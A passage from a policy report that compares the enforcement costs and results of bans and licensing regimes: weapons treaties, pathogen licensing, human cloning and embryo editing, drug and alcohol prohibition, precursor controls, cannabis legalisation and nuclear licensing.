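The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, shows what a similar ban costs when it includes verification. Its members must declare chemical weapons, former weapons plants and certain civilian factories. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks those declarations by inspection. It had about 500 staff around 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW)*. The 2026 budget its members approved is €82.9 million, including €33.2 million for verification, and it provides for 210 inspections of civilian industry (OPCW, 2025).

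| | Biological weapons | Chemical weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | Just over $2.1 million | €82.9 million (2026) |
| Permanent staff | 4 | About 500 |
| Routine inspections | None | 210 of civilian industry (2026) |
| Body that investigates suspected breaches | Security Council, subject to veto | OPCW, with its own inspectors |

The chemical ban costs more than 40 times as much to run. Its whole verification budget works out to about €158,000 per industry inspection, although it also pays for other verification work. €82.9 million is still a small sum for a treaty with more than 190 members.

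The biological convention has no equivalent of the OPCW's inspectorate, whose clearest success is disarmament. By July 2023 the inspectorate had confirmed the destruction of every stockpile that members had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes. It could also act quickly. When Syria agreed to give up its chemical weapons in 2013, the OPCW made its decision on a Friday and inspectors were in Damascus the following Tuesday, as its director-general recalled in Arms Control Law's *Üzümcü*.

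But inspection did not stop states determined to cheat. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals but kept some capacity back. OPCW investigators later concluded that its forces had carried out several chemical attacks after it joined the treaty, including one at Douma in 2018 that killed 43 people. Western governments also blame Russia for the 2018 nerve agent attack on a former spy in England. In July 2026 Britain imposed sanctions on seven Russian scientists and two laboratories over that attack and the death of opposition leader Alexei Navalny in 2024, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Britain Sanctions Russian Scientists Behind Chemical Attacks* (2026). According to a Reuters report in CBW Magazine (2025), Dutch and German intelligence agencies found widespread Russian use of banned chemicals in Ukraine, and Ukraine asked the OPCW to investigate. Russia denies violating the treaty.

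Known breaches since 2000 are a poor way to compare the biological and chemical bans, although the biological ban looks more successful by that measure. Chemical attacks leave victims and residues that investigators can test, while a biological programme may leave no trace outside its facilities until someone uses the weapon or defects. Armies have also found chemical weapons more useful, because they act quickly and do not spread from person to person. The inspectorate's main advantage is that it can turn suspicion into an official finding, but €82.9 million does not ensure that a violator is punished when it is powerful or has a powerful ally.

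### Licences for dangerous pathogens

Much of the day-to-day work of keeping biological weapons out of private hands happens through national licensing. The American system began after Larry Wayne Harris, a man with white supremacist links, ordered plague bacteria by mail in 1995. Owning them was not a crime, so prosecutors charged him with fraud. In 1996 Congress passed a law to control transfers of the most dangerous pathogens and toxins, known as select agents. Congress extended the controls to possession after someone mailed anthrax spores to journalists and senators in 2001, killing five people.

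Under the Federal Select Agent Program, a laboratory must register before it holds any listed agent, and the FBI screens everyone who will have access. Inspectors check the laboratory's security, safety procedures and records. The programme covers fewer than 250 organisations, so its officials can know every licence holder, which would be impossible in the painkiller trade.

The main risk in such a system is diversion. The FBI concluded that an American army scientist sent the 2001 anthrax letters, using anthrax from an army laboratory. The suspect killed himself before prosecutors could bring charges, and a National Academy of Sciences panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the spores came from. The investigation took some 600,000 hours, or 300 years of full-time work at 2,000 hours a year. The convention's budget does not include any of that work.

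Registered laboratories can also make dangerous mistakes. From 2004 to 2015 an army laboratory in Utah made 575 shipments of live anthrax to 194 laboratories and contractors, according to the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor. The senders believed they had killed the bacteria. They held the right licences, and more than a decade of inspections had not revealed that their method was failing.

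The system imposes considerable compliance costs on researchers. Dias and colleagues (2010), in *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act on select agent research in the United States*, counted papers on anthrax and Ebola before and after Congress tightened the rules. Research continued to grow, but each paper took roughly two to five times as much grant money. The rules probably don't explain the whole increase, because the government also greatly increased biodefence funding in those years, and a field that expands so fast may produce fewer papers per dollar whatever the rules.

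An unlicensed laboratory can go unnoticed for a long time. In December 2022 a city code officer in Reedley, California, saw a garden hose coming out of the wall of a supposedly empty warehouse. Inside was an unlicensed laboratory with about a thousand mice and containers labelled with the names of several infectious diseases. Federal officials reported no select agents there, but a congressional committee criticised them for refusing to test many of the samples. Private and local detection of this kind makes some bans cheap to enforce, although here it depended largely on luck.

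### Who has wanted a biological weapon?

The ban on biological weapons has cost little to enforce partly because most governments had better options, although the Soviet leadership clearly didn't think the weapons were useless. A biological attack takes days to have an effect, depends on the weather and may infect the attacker's own side, and a state with nuclear weapons already has a more reliable deterrent. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) treats military value as the most important influence on whether states want to restrict a weapon. Nixon gave up the American programme more than two years before the treaty opened for signature, which suggests that low demand came before the ban and helped to make it possible.

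Private groups face a different obstacle, the technical difficulty of making and using biological weapons. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, and it tried to use biological agents several times in the early 1990s without killing anyone. It then turned to the chemical nerve agent sarin and killed 13 people on the Tokyo underground in 1995. UN publications reflect an unsettled debate about how far this difficulty still protects the public. The Implementation Support Unit describes biological weapons as relatively easy to develop, transfer and conceal compared with other weapons of mass destruction. The disarmament office's booklet says that a number of experts still see considerable practical hurdles, particularly for non-state groups. These views can both be true if the first compares biological weapons with nuclear ones and the second is about amateurs.

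Technical difficulty costs taxpayers nothing, but it does not last forever. At the opening of the August 2026 talks, the chair cited recent reports that researchers had used artificial intelligence to design viruses not seen in nature. If expertise becomes easier to get, the ban will depend more on enforcement that its members have so far declined to fund.

### Human cloning: many laws and no confirmed births

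Cloning a person would mean replacing the nucleus of a human egg with the nucleus of a body cell, stimulating the egg to develop and placing the embryo in a woman's womb. The child would be a genetic near-copy of the person who supplied the cell. Legislators became concerned about human cloning in February 1997, when Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell.

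Dozens of countries now ban reproductive cloning, some with severe penalties. French law classes it as a crime against the human species and allows up to 30 years in prison. Germany's ban dates from 1990, before Dolly the sheep was cloned, and also covers cloning embryos for research. The United States has no federal statute against cloning, but several states forbid it, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) maintains that anyone attempting it would need its permission.

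A worldwide treaty on human cloning failed because governments could not agree on what to ban. Almost every government opposed reproductive cloning, and in 2001 France and Germany proposed a treaty to outlaw it. The United States, Costa Rica and others insisted that the ban also cover cloning embryos for research. In March 2005 the UN General Assembly instead adopted a non-binding declaration, by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions. It called on states to prohibit all forms of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity", a phrase each side could interpret in its own way. The declaration has no enforcement body and no budget.

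Nobody has confirmed the birth of a cloned human. Clonaid, a company founded by members of the Raëlian religious movement, announced one in December 2002 but never allowed an independent DNA test. A journalist who had agreed to arrange the testing withdrew within days and said the story might be a hoax. The Italian fertility doctor Severino Antinori claimed in 2002 that a patient was carrying a clone, but produced no evidence. Panayiotis Zavos, a Kentucky fertility specialist, said in 2009 that he had transferred 11 cloned embryos to four women, none of whom had a lasting pregnancy.

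A family could in principle be hiding a cloned child, and no inspector is looking for one. But the people who claimed to have cloned a child wanted publicity, and a simple DNA comparison proving it would have made them famous. They never provided one, which is better evidence that no child has been cloned than a lack of official reports would be.

### Why no one seems to have done it

The American case suggests that criminal law is not the main reason there are no confirmed human clones. Large parts of the United States have no law against reproductive cloning and only light regulation of fertility clinics, yet no clone has been confirmed there. If prison sentences were the main deterrent, the first births should have come from places without them.

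High failure rates were probably the greatest obstacle to human cloning in the early years. The team that made Dolly started with 277 reconstructed eggs, transferred the 29 usable embryos to 13 ewes, and produced one lamb. Fertility doctors often collect about ten eggs from a woman in one treatment cycle. At the Dolly rate, a single birth would take about 28 cycles and 13 women willing to carry the pregnancies. Anyone organising this in secret would need dozens of people, many of them disappointed or injured, to keep quiet.

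Results in monkeys were not much more encouraging. In 2018, Chinese scientists announced the first two monkeys cloned by the Dolly method, produced from fetal cells after 79 embryos were transferred to 21 females. Cells from adult monkeys are the better comparison for someone who wants to copy a living person. Using those, the scientists transferred 181 embryos to 42 females, which led to two births, and both infants soon died.

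The necessary skill was also rare. The South Korean scientist Hwang Woo-suk claimed in 2004 and 2005 to have obtained stem cells from cloned human embryos, but investigators found that he had used more than 2,000 human eggs and fabricated the results. A team in Oregon succeeded in 2013, and only a few groups have done so since. People with this ability usually work in universities or licensed clinics and depend on grants, journals and medical registration, so an employer or professional body can punish them without a police investigation.

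Professional sanctions would not have been enough if many patients had wanted clones, as India's ban on prenatal sex tests shows. India made it a crime in 1994 for doctors to reveal the sex of a fetus. Like the cloning law, the ban threatens doctors with prison and the loss of their careers, since they can be suspended from practice. But many families wanted to select for sons, ultrasound was cheap, and a doctor could pass on the answer with a gesture. The number of girls under seven for every 1,000 boys fell from 945 in the 1991 census to about 918 in 2011.

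Few people have a comparable reason to want a clone. Infertile couples can usually turn to IVF or to donated eggs, sperm or embryos, all of which are safer and more likely to work. Cloning would appeal mainly to people who want a genetic copy of themselves or of someone who has died. Some owners do pay around $50,000 to clone a dog because they want to replace a particular companion, but anyone trying to clone a person would also have to find women willing to go through failed pregnancies.

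Low demand seems the most durable of these explanations. Cloning methods are improving, and Chinese researchers reported in 2024 that a cloned rhesus monkey had survived for more than two years. If many people wanted human clones, that progress should already be attracting clinics in countries with weak laws.

### Britain's hybrid regime

Britain bans reproductive cloning and licenses research on cloned embryos. Parliament passed the ban in 2001, within weeks of a court ruling that cloned embryos fell outside the existing fertility law. Placing a cloned embryo in a woman carries up to ten years in prison. Scientists who want to make cloned embryos for research can apply to the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, which also licenses IVF clinics. They must not keep an embryo beyond 14 days. The authority issued its first cloning licence in 2004, to a team at Newcastle.

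Under this arrangement, a licensed laboratory could in principle pass an embryo to a clinic, but no such case has come to light. A doctor would need to carry out the transfer in a clinic that the same authority licenses and inspects, and would risk losing the right to offer any fertility treatment. The cloning ban is also cheap partly because Britain can enforce it through an existing licensing regime, funded mostly by clinics' fees. Inspectors already visited fertility clinics for other reasons, so the ban adds almost nothing to Britain's spending.

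### Edited babies

Embryo editing, which changes an embryo's DNA in a way that the child's descendants can inherit, is the closest anyone has come to a serious breach in this field. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third edited child was born later. Chinese guidelines from 2003 forbade using such embryos to start a pregnancy but carried no criminal penalty.

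He Jiankui's team evaded several checks. A Chinese court found that they had forged an ethics approval and arranged for other men to take blood tests in place of fathers with HIV, whom the rules barred from fertility treatment. Some foreign scientists knew of the plan but did not report it publicly. The public learned of the trial when a journalist at *MIT Technology Review* found its entry in a public registry, just before He presented the work himself. In December 2019 the court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan for practising medicine illegally. It gave two colleagues shorter sentences.

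The punishment cost the state little because it took only one investigation and one trial, but the offense was detected because the offender wanted recognition. A clinic that wanted only paying customers would have kept the work secret. China has since amended its criminal code to punish anyone who implants an edited or cloned human embryo, with up to seven years in prison for the worst cases.

A ban on embryo editing is harder to maintain than a ban on cloning, because editing uses tools that many laboratories already have and could appeal to parents who fear passing on a disease or who hope for a healthier or more intelligent child. Preventive, a San Francisco company, announced in October 2025 that it had raised $30 million to study embryo editing. *The Wall Street Journal* reported the next month that the company had been looking for places that allow the work, including the United Arab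 Emirates. Preventive says it will not go ahead unless research shows the technique to be safe. Another American start-up, Manhattan Genomics, plans to begin with animals.

American law helps to explain the interest in other countries. Since 2015 Congress has attached a condition to the FDA's funding that prevents it from considering any application to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. Nobody may start such a pregnancy without the agency's permission, so the licence requirement works as a ban. A New York fertility doctor, John Zhang, has already gone abroad for a different procedure, which combined one woman's egg nucleus with another woman's egg. In 2016 he announced the birth of a boy from an embryo he had transferred in Mexico, where, he told *New Scientist*, "there are no rules". Britain decided in 2015 to license a similar procedure, and doctors in Newcastle reported eight births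 from it in 2025.

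## What has drug prohibition cost, and what changed where licences replaced it?

Drug prohibition has cost far more to enforce than the bans on biological weapons and human cloning, because far more people want to break it. About 331 million people used drugs in 2024, a record, according to UN News' *Global drug use reaches record high as increasingly potent synthetic drugs spread* (2026). The United States replaced its ban on alcohol with licences in 1933, and Canada and about half the American states have done the same for cannabis since 2012.

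### The American drug budget

The White House Office of National Drug Control Policy (ONDCP) oversees a budget of about $44 billion across 19 federal agencies, according to its *2026 National Drug Control Strategy Released* (2026). ONDCP's *National Drug Control Budget* (2024) gives the most recent complete breakdown by purpose, which is for the fiscal year 2025 request.

| Purpose | 2016 ($ billion) | 2025 request ($ billion) | Share of 2025 request |
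|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment | 9.8 | 21.8 | 49.1% |
| Prevention | 1.5 | 2.9 | 6.5% |
| Domestic law enforcement, including prisons | 9.3 | 12.2 | 27.5% |
| Interdiction (stopping shipments) | 4.7 | 6.5 | 14.7% |
| International programmes | 1.5 | 1.0 | 2.3% |
| Total | 26.9 | 44.5 | 100% |

Only the last three purposes, which total $19.8 billion, are enforcement costs. Treatment would be needed whatever the law, since people also become addicted to legal drugs. Medicare and Medicaid, the public health insurance programmes, provide more than half of the treatment money. Treatment also accounts for about two-thirds of the budget's growth since 2016. Enforcement spending rose by 27% over the same period, slightly less than consumer prices.

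More recent budgets have favoured enforcement. For fiscal year 2026, the White House's *National Drug Control Budget* (2025) requested $6.9 billion for interdiction, $4.1 billion for federal prisons and $3.1 billion for the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), but left the treatment total undecided. In July 2026 the White House (2026) announced another $277 million for regional drug policing. The administration has also proposed cuts to treatment for 2027, according to the Global Health Advocacy Incubator's *Funding the 2026 National Drug Control Strategy* (2026).

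### Arrests, prisons and the costs outside the budget

States, counties and cities pay for most of the policing and imprisonment, so the federal budget leaves out that spending. Police made 870,874 drug arrests in 2023, 88% of them for possession, according to FBI estimates in Drug Policy Facts' *Estimated Annual Number of Arrests for Drug Offenses in the US*. They made about 414,000 arrests for violent crime in 2025, according to the FBI's *UCR Summary of Reported Crimes in the Nation, 2025* (2026). The drug figures are rough because some police forces do not report. Filter's *What the Latest Chaotic FBI Data Say About US Drug Arrests* also describes inconsistencies so large that experts disagree about whether some totals are too high or too low.

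Sawyer, Nam-Sonenstein and Wagner count about 362,000 people in custody for drug offences in *Mass Incarceration* (2026), roughly a fifth of everyone in American prisons and jails. State prisons hold 139,000 of them and local jails 136,000, so the federal prison budget covers only about a quarter. Assuming, for illustration, that each person held by a state or county costs $50,000 a year, states and counties spend about $14 billion a year holding them, more than the whole federal budget for domestic drug enforcement. In *The Budgetary Effects of Ending Drug Prohibition* (2018), Jeffrey Miron estimated that drug prohibition cost state and local governments $29 billion a year, including police and courts, and the federal government $18 billion.

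These figures exclude the earnings that people lose after a conviction, the violence between traffickers and the deaths of users who could not know what they were taking. They also exclude what buyers spend. RAND, an American research institute, estimated that buyers spent nearly $150 billion on cannabis, cocaine, heroin and methamphetamine in 2016.

Even with this much enforcement, any one user's risk of conviction in a given year is small. Worldwide, 5.9 million people had formal contact with police or courts over drug offences in 2024, and courts convicted about 2.2 million, according to the UN Office on Drugs and Crime's *World Drug Report 2026*. That is about one conviction for every 150 users, and some of those convicted were dealers.

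### What the spending has done to prices and use

Prohibition makes drugs much more expensive. In a 2003 paper, Miron estimated that cocaine cost 2.5 to 5 times as much as it would in a lawful market, and heroin 8 to 19 times as much. These are among the lower estimates, and they depend on guesses about lawful markets that do not exist.

Tougher enforcement of an existing ban seems to add much less to prices. The number of Americans in prison for drug offences rose fifteen-fold between 1980 and 2000. Ilyana Kuziemko and Steven Levitt calculated in 2004 that the harsher punishment since 1985 had raised cocaine prices by only 5% to 15%. Other forces more than offset that increase. Dan Werb and colleagues found in 2013 that American heroin and cocaine prices, adjusted for inflation and purity, fell by about 80% between 1990 and 2007.

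Comparisons between states also suggest that imprisonment has little effect on drug use. The Pew Charitable Trusts found no statistically significant relationship between a state's rate of drug imprisonment and its drug use, drug arrests or overdose deaths (quoted in Drug Policy Facts' *Drugs and Prisons, Jails, Probation, and Parole*). Tennessee imprisoned drug offenders at more than three times New Jersey's rate, but residents of both states reported almost the same level of drug use. States with worse drug problems may choose harsher sentences, which could hide some deterrent effect, but a large one should still have been visible.

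The share of people aged 15 to 64 worldwide who used a drug rose from 5.2% in 2014 to 6.2% in 2024, according to DB Recovery Resources' *UNODC World Drug Report 2026*. Cannabis had 256 million users, opioids 63 million and cocaine 25 million. The newspaper Dawn, citing the previous year's UN survey, reported that cocaine users had increased from 17 million to 25 million in ten years, while seizures reached a record 2,275 tons. The record seizures are weak evidence that enforcement is working, since traffickers may have shipped more.

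Fentanyl, a synthetic opioid, may be a recent exception. The Department of Justice reports that the average purity of fentanyl powder in DEA tests fell from 19.5% to 10.3%, and that the share of pills with a potentially lethal dose fell from 76% to 29% in two years. American overdose deaths fell from roughly 110,000 in 2023 to about 80,000 in 2024, and to around 72,000 in provisional data through late 2025. The drug-policy researchers Peter Reuter and Jonathan Caulkins, among others, suspect a supply shock, possibly because China tightened its controls on the chemicals used to make fentanyl. Wider use of naloxone, which reverses overdoses, and better access to treatment probably helped too, and many of the people at greatest risk had already died. These explanations are hard to separate because they all apply to the same years.

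### Alcohol prohibition and repeal

From January 1920 to December 1933, the US constitution banned making, selling and transporting alcoholic drinks, but not drinking them. Doctors could still prescribe whiskey, and factories could use industrial alcohol with a permit, so bootleggers could divert lawful supplies as well as run their own stills.

The federal government spent little on enforcing Prohibition at first. The annual budget of its Prohibition agency rose from $4.4 million to $13.4 million during the 1920s, and the Coast Guard spent about another $13 million a year on stopping smugglers. The combined total is roughly $500 million a year in today's money, or about $4 per American, compared with $58 per American in the 2025 request for federal drug enforcement. States were supposed to share the work, but many did little, and New York repealed its enforcement law in 1923.

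Nobody recorded how much Americans drank during Prohibition, so Miron and Zwiebel's *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition* estimates it from deaths, mental health records and crime statistics linked to drinking. Consumption fell at first to about 30% of its earlier level, then recovered within several years to 60–70%. By that estimate, the ban still prevented about a third of drinking at the end, roughly half its initial effect.

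Later work suggests that Prohibition deserves less of the credit. The Cato Institute, which argues against prohibition, points out that drinking had been falling steadily before 1920. Many states were already dry, and the federal government had restricted alcohol during the First World War. *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption* (Miron, 1999) concluded that the national ban had only a modest effect and might even have increased drinking. One possible reason was that bootleggers could avoid the law so cheaply that prices rose little. Dills and Miron later estimated that constitutional prohibition reduced deaths from cirrhosis, a liver disease often caused by drinking, by about 10–20%. Cirrhosis is an imperfect guide because deaths fall soon after people stop drinking but can take decades to rise when they start again. The 10–20% figure is the more cautious estimate of the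 national ban's effect because it does not credit the ban with all the earlier changes.

Miron and Zwiebel found that alcohol consumption just after repeal was almost the same as in Prohibition's last years, and that it took about another decade to return to its pre-Prohibition level. States replaced the ban with licensed sellers or state-owned shops, and some counties stayed dry. Federal alcohol taxes brought in about $259 million in the fiscal year that included repeal, roughly ten times what the government had been spending on enforcement.

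Evasion continued under licensing. Moonshiners, who distilled spirits without a licence, kept federal agents busy in the South for decades, mainly because they could undercut sellers who paid the liquor tax. But most drinkers had no reason to buy from them once a legal shop was nearby, and the illicit trade became small enough for governments to tolerate.

### Smaller, stronger and newer drugs

A ban on one drug can push suppliers towards another that is easier to hide. Opponents of prohibition call a version of this the "iron law of prohibition", the idea that tougher enforcement leads to more potent drugs. During alcohol prohibition, bootleggers favoured spirits over beer because a truckload of whiskey held far more alcohol and sold for far more.

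The same reasoning helps explain the shift to fentanyl, which is about 50 times as strong as heroin. Suppose a courier charges $10,000 to carry a kilogram of either drug across a border. One kilogram of fentanyl replaces 50 kilograms of heroin, so carrying the equivalent of a kilogram of heroin costs only $200. Fentanyl also needs no poppy fields, which governments can see from the air, and a chemist with the right ingredients can make it anywhere. During 2025 the DEA seized more than 4,400 kg of fentanyl and 47.2 million fentanyl pills, but less than 2,000 kg of heroin, according to the Department of Justice.

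Enforcement only partly explains the change. Fentanyl would be cheaper to produce than heroin even if both were legal, and many users did not choose it, because dealers mixed it into heroin or pressed it into fake tablets. Restrictions on a legal product also contributed. In 2010 the maker of OxyContin, a prescription painkiller, made the tablet harder to crush and inject. Abby Alpert, David Powell and Rosalie Pacula found that heroin deaths then rose fastest in the states with the most OxyContin misuse, and that users switching to heroin could explain up to 80% of the national increase in heroin deaths over the next few years.

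Chemists can also alter a molecule so that it no longer matches the wording of the law. UNODC counted 755 new psychoactive substances, a category that includes these altered drugs, on the world market in 2024, including 118 that had not appeared before. The count depends partly on how thoroughly laboratories look, and many of these drugs never sell widely. But a regulator who needs months to ban each one separately will always be behind.

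Governments have responded by banning whole chemical families. China did this for fentanyl-related substances in 2019, and the United States now does the same, as ONDCP's *National Drug Control Strategy* (2026) describes. A class ban removes the reward for making small changes to a molecule, but traffickers can still get around it. Chinese suppliers shifted from finished fentanyl to selling ingredients to Mexican producers, and some traffickers have turned to nitazenes, a family of strong opioids with a different structure. Class bans can also cover harmless compounds, which researchers then need permission to study.

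### Controlling the ingredients of methamphetamine

Governments can also try to control a drug's ingredients. Methamphetamine is the best-studied case because, for many years, American producers needed ephedrine or pseudoephedrine, which are also used in cold medicines. Only a few factories in the world make these chemicals in bulk, so they are a possible chokepoint, meaning a scarce input or small group of suppliers that nearly all of an activity depends on.

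James Cunningham and Lon-Mu Liu studied four federal controls, introduced between 1989 and 1997, on chemicals used to make methamphetamine. They used monthly records of methamphetamine-related hospital admissions in western states and compared the trend before each control with admissions afterwards. After three controls aimed at chemicals that large producers used, admissions fell by 35% to 71%. The fourth, on products used mainly by small producers, had little or no effect. The falls did not last, and admissions were rising again before later controls took effect.

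Carlos Dobkin and Nancy Nicosia examined one of these episodes more closely. In May 1995 the DEA shut down two suppliers that may have provided more than half of the ingredients for American methamphetamine. Using mainly Californian data, they found these changes:

| Measure | Effect | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Tripled | 4 months |
| Purity | Fell from 90% to 20% | About 18 months |
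| Hospital admissions for amphetamines | Fell by 50% | About 18 months |
| Treatment admissions | Fell by 35% | About 18 months |

Methamphetamine use among people under arrest also fell by 55%, but Dobkin and Nicosia found no substantial fall in violent or property crime. Cunningham and Liu instead attributed the 1995 disruption to a regulation that took effect three months after the raids, and the two events are too close together to separate completely. In either case, the government halved the measured harm for a time by restricting a single input, at a tiny fraction of the cost of imprisoning users.

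Later controls on retail sales were less effective because they missed the main suppliers. American states, and then Congress in 2006, put cold medicines behind the pharmacy counter and limited how much each customer could buy. Police found methamphetamine laboratories or their waste about 24,000 times in 2004 and about 7,000 times in 2007. The number then doubled by 2010, as producers sent groups of people to buy small amounts from many shops and learned to make the drug in a single bottle. Dobkin, Nicosia and Matthew Weinberg (2014) estimated that the state rules cut the number of laboratories by 36%. This meant fewer fires and less toxic waste, but the researchers found no change in methamphetamine use, price or purity, because large Mexican producers already supplied most of the market.

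Mexico then banned most uses of pseudoephedrine in 2008. Traffickers switched to an older method that uses phenyl-2-propanone, which they could make from many common industrial materials. Within a few years their methamphetamine was more than 90% pure and cheaper than before. In 2025 methamphetamine made up 28.7% of all drug identifications in American police laboratories, more than twice fentanyl's share, according to DEA's *Drug Cases Submitted to Participating Federal, State, and Local Laboratories*. Controls on ingredients had worked only while producers had no good substitute, and each successful control gave them a reason to find one.

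### Cannabis in Canada and California

Cannabis is the closest thing to a before-and-after test of replacing a ban with licences. Licensed shops opened to all adults in California in January 2018 and across Canada that October. Each has about 40 million people, but Canada has moved much more of the trade into legal shops.

| | Canada | California |
|---|---|---|
| Early legal market | 47% of users got at least some legally (early 2019) | 26% of spending (2019) |
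| Later legal market | 73% of users usually bought legally (2023) | About 38% of consumption (2024) |
| Licensed shops | More than 3,000 | About 1,200 |
| Main cannabis tax | C$1 a gram or 10% of the producer's price, whichever is higher | 15% of the retail price, plus local taxes |

The Canadian shares come from government surveys of users and the Californian ones from industry and state-commissioned estimates of sales and consumption, so they do not measure exactly the same thing. But the gap is too large for measurement alone to explain. Statistics Canada's spending data also show that legal sales overtook illegal ones in the second half of 2020, about two years after the shops opened.

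Neither Canada nor California made it cheap to sell cannabis legally. Canadian growers need security clearance and pay an annual fee of 2.3% of revenue, with a minimum of C$23,000 for large producers. When wholesale prices fell, the fixed duty of C$1 a gram took a third or more of many producers' revenue, and by 2023 the industry owed about C$200 million in unpaid duty. A Californian shop pays up to $96,000 a year for its state licence and also needs approval from its city or county. State and local taxes can add more than 30% to the customer's bill. California abolished its tax on growers in 2022, then raised its retail tax to 19% in July 2025 and cut it back to 15% three months later.

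Canada also taxes cannabis heavily, so taxes alone are unlikely to explain California's weaker result. Access to shops probably matters more. Canada has nearly three times as many licensed shops for a similar number of people, and its provinces also sell online. More than half of California's cities and counties do not allow cannabis shops, so many residents can buy more easily from an unlicensed dealer or delivery service. In Ontario, Canada's largest province, only about two dozen shops were open in the spring of 2019, and the legal share grew as the province allowed hundreds more. Legal prices also fell over the same period, from C$10.30 a gram in late 2019, when illegal cannabis cost C$5.73, so the new shops do not explain all of the growth.

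California's growers also have a large illegal market outside the state. A study for the state's cannabis regulator estimated that unlicensed farms produced about 11.4 million pounds in 2024 and licensed farms 1.4 million. Californians could not have used that much, so most of it must have gone to other states, many of which still ban cannabis. Cheaper licences would not bring those growers into the legal market, because a licence does not allow them to sell across state lines. Canada legalised cannabis nationwide, which removed most of this demand within its borders.

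Penalties differ too. When California introduced an expensive licence, it also reduced most unlicensed growing and selling from a felony to a misdemeanour, so growers and sellers who avoided the expense faced lighter penalties than before. In Canada, unlicensed sale can still bring up to 14 years in prison, although such sentences are rare.

### Fewer arrests, but still some policing

Police-recorded cannabis offences in Canada fell from about 48,000 in 2017 to fewer than 20,000 in 2019. In California, felony marijuana arrests fell from about 7,900 in 2016 to 2,100 in 2017, after voters approved legalisation but before licensed shops opened. The state had seen a larger drop in 2011, when it reduced possession of small amounts to an offence like a traffic ticket and misdemeanour marijuana arrests fell from about 55,000 to 8,000 in one year. Most of the fall in arrests therefore came from no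 longer arresting users, which a government can do without licensing anyone to sell.

Marijuana arrests have also fallen nationally. American police made more than 870,000 in 2007, according to NORML's *Marijuana Possession Arrests Comprised Over 20% of All Drug-Related Arrests in 2024* (2025), and at least 218,152 in 2025, according to NORML's *60 Percent of All Marijuana Arrests Nationwide Occurred in These Ten States* (2026). NORML campaigns for legalisation, but its counts come from the FBI, which changed its method in 2021. Police in Texas alone made about 29,000 of the 2025 arrests. Another campaign group, the Marijuana Policy Project, calculated that arrest rates fell by an average of 85.5% after states legalised, as reported in Law360's *Legalizing Pot Leads To Fewer Arrests, Report Says* (2026). In Illinois, however, police still made 5,731 possession arrests in 2025, even though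 the state has legal shops.

Governments still have to police the illegal sellers who remain. In 2017 Canada set aside C$113.5 million over five years, or about C$23 million a year, to keep organised crime out of the cannabis trade and stop smuggling. Provinces and cities spend additional money. California gives public safety a fifth of the cannabis tax revenue left after administrative and research costs. That came to about $134 million in 2022–23, although part of it pays for work on drug-impaired driving. These sums are small compared with the taxes from licensed sales, so both governments can fund enforcement from the legal trade, which a government cannot do under a ban.

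Use has increased as well. In Canada's national cannabis survey, the share of people aged 16 and over who had used the drug in the past year rose from 22% in 2018 to 26% in 2023. American adults reported use at or near record levels in 2025, according to NIH's *Elevated use of cannabis, nicotine among U.S. adults continues into 2025* (2026). But the American rise began long before the first licensed shops opened, and people may be more willing to report use once it is legal. The rise in heavy use is more worrying. Caulkins found that 17.7 million Americans used cannabis daily or nearly every day in 2022, up from fewer than one million in 1992, and that they outnumbered daily drinkers. Lower prices help the heaviest users most because they spend the most on the drug.

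### Is prohibition worth its cost?

Supporters of prohibition can point to the drinking that returned after 1933 and to the high price of illegal drugs. Alcohol and tobacco, which are legal, have far more users than heroin or cocaine. Some of that difference comes from custom and from the drugs themselves, but open sale, advertising and much lower prices probably contribute too. The elasticity estimates discussed earlier suggest that demand for drugs is not very sensitive to price, but even a modest response matters when the price could fall by three-quarters or more.

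Critics reply that the gain is too small to justify the costs. Transform, a British charity that supports legal regulation, calls the system a "staggering generational failure" in *Four takeaways from this year's World Drug Report* (2026). IDPC, a network of drug-reform groups, criticises the UN in *Documenting failure, avoiding solutions* (2026) for recording the growth of the trade every year without seriously considering alternatives. Growing use shows that prohibition has failed to create a drug-free world, once an official UN aim, but it cannot show how many people would have used drugs without the ban.

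The two sides partly disagree because most of the evidence for prohibition concerns the effect of having a ban at all, while much of the evidence against it concerns the extra arrests and prison sentences. A government could keep its ban on selling heroin and imprison far fewer people, probably with little effect on the price. The case for licensing is stronger for cannabis, because police had been making hundreds of thousands of arrests a year over a drug that rarely kills. The increase in daily cannabis use is still a harm, which a higher tax could limit if legal shops could still compete with illegal sellers.

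No country licenses shops to sell heroin or fentanyl to the public, so there is no equivalent test for the most dangerous drugs. Switzerland has a much narrower licence, under which clinics have since 1994 given medical heroin, usually under supervision, to people for whom other treatments have failed. Patients in the Swiss programme and in later trials elsewhere used less street heroin and committed fewer crimes. The programme serves fewer than 2,000 people, and Switzerland still prosecutes heroin dealers.

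## What does it take to license nuclear materials?

Nuclear materials have a large legal trade and a very small illegal one, the reverse of heroin. The US regulator that licenses their users costs nearly $1 billion a year, and licence holders pay most of that. International inspection covers most of the world for roughly €150 million. Several states have evaded the system, mostly by building undeclared plants.

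### National licences and international inspections

In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses reactors, fuel plants and many users of radioactive material, such as hospitals and companies that X-ray pipe welds. Its licences set conditions on safety, security and record-keeping, and it can fine a holder, order a shutdown or withdraw the licence. It also lets about 40 states license smaller users. The NRC has roughly 2,000 licensees for radioactive material, and those states have more than 15,000.

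The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, known as safeguards, but doesn't license anyone. By June 2025, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force, according to the IAEA. The five recognised nuclear-weapon states accept inspections only at civilian facilities that they choose to offer.

A national regulator can stop a company from mishandling uranium, but it is unlikely to stop its own government from building a bomb. The IAEA exists to address the second problem. It has no power to punish a state that breaks its agreement, but its 35-nation board can report the state to the UN Security Council.

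### What the American regulator costs

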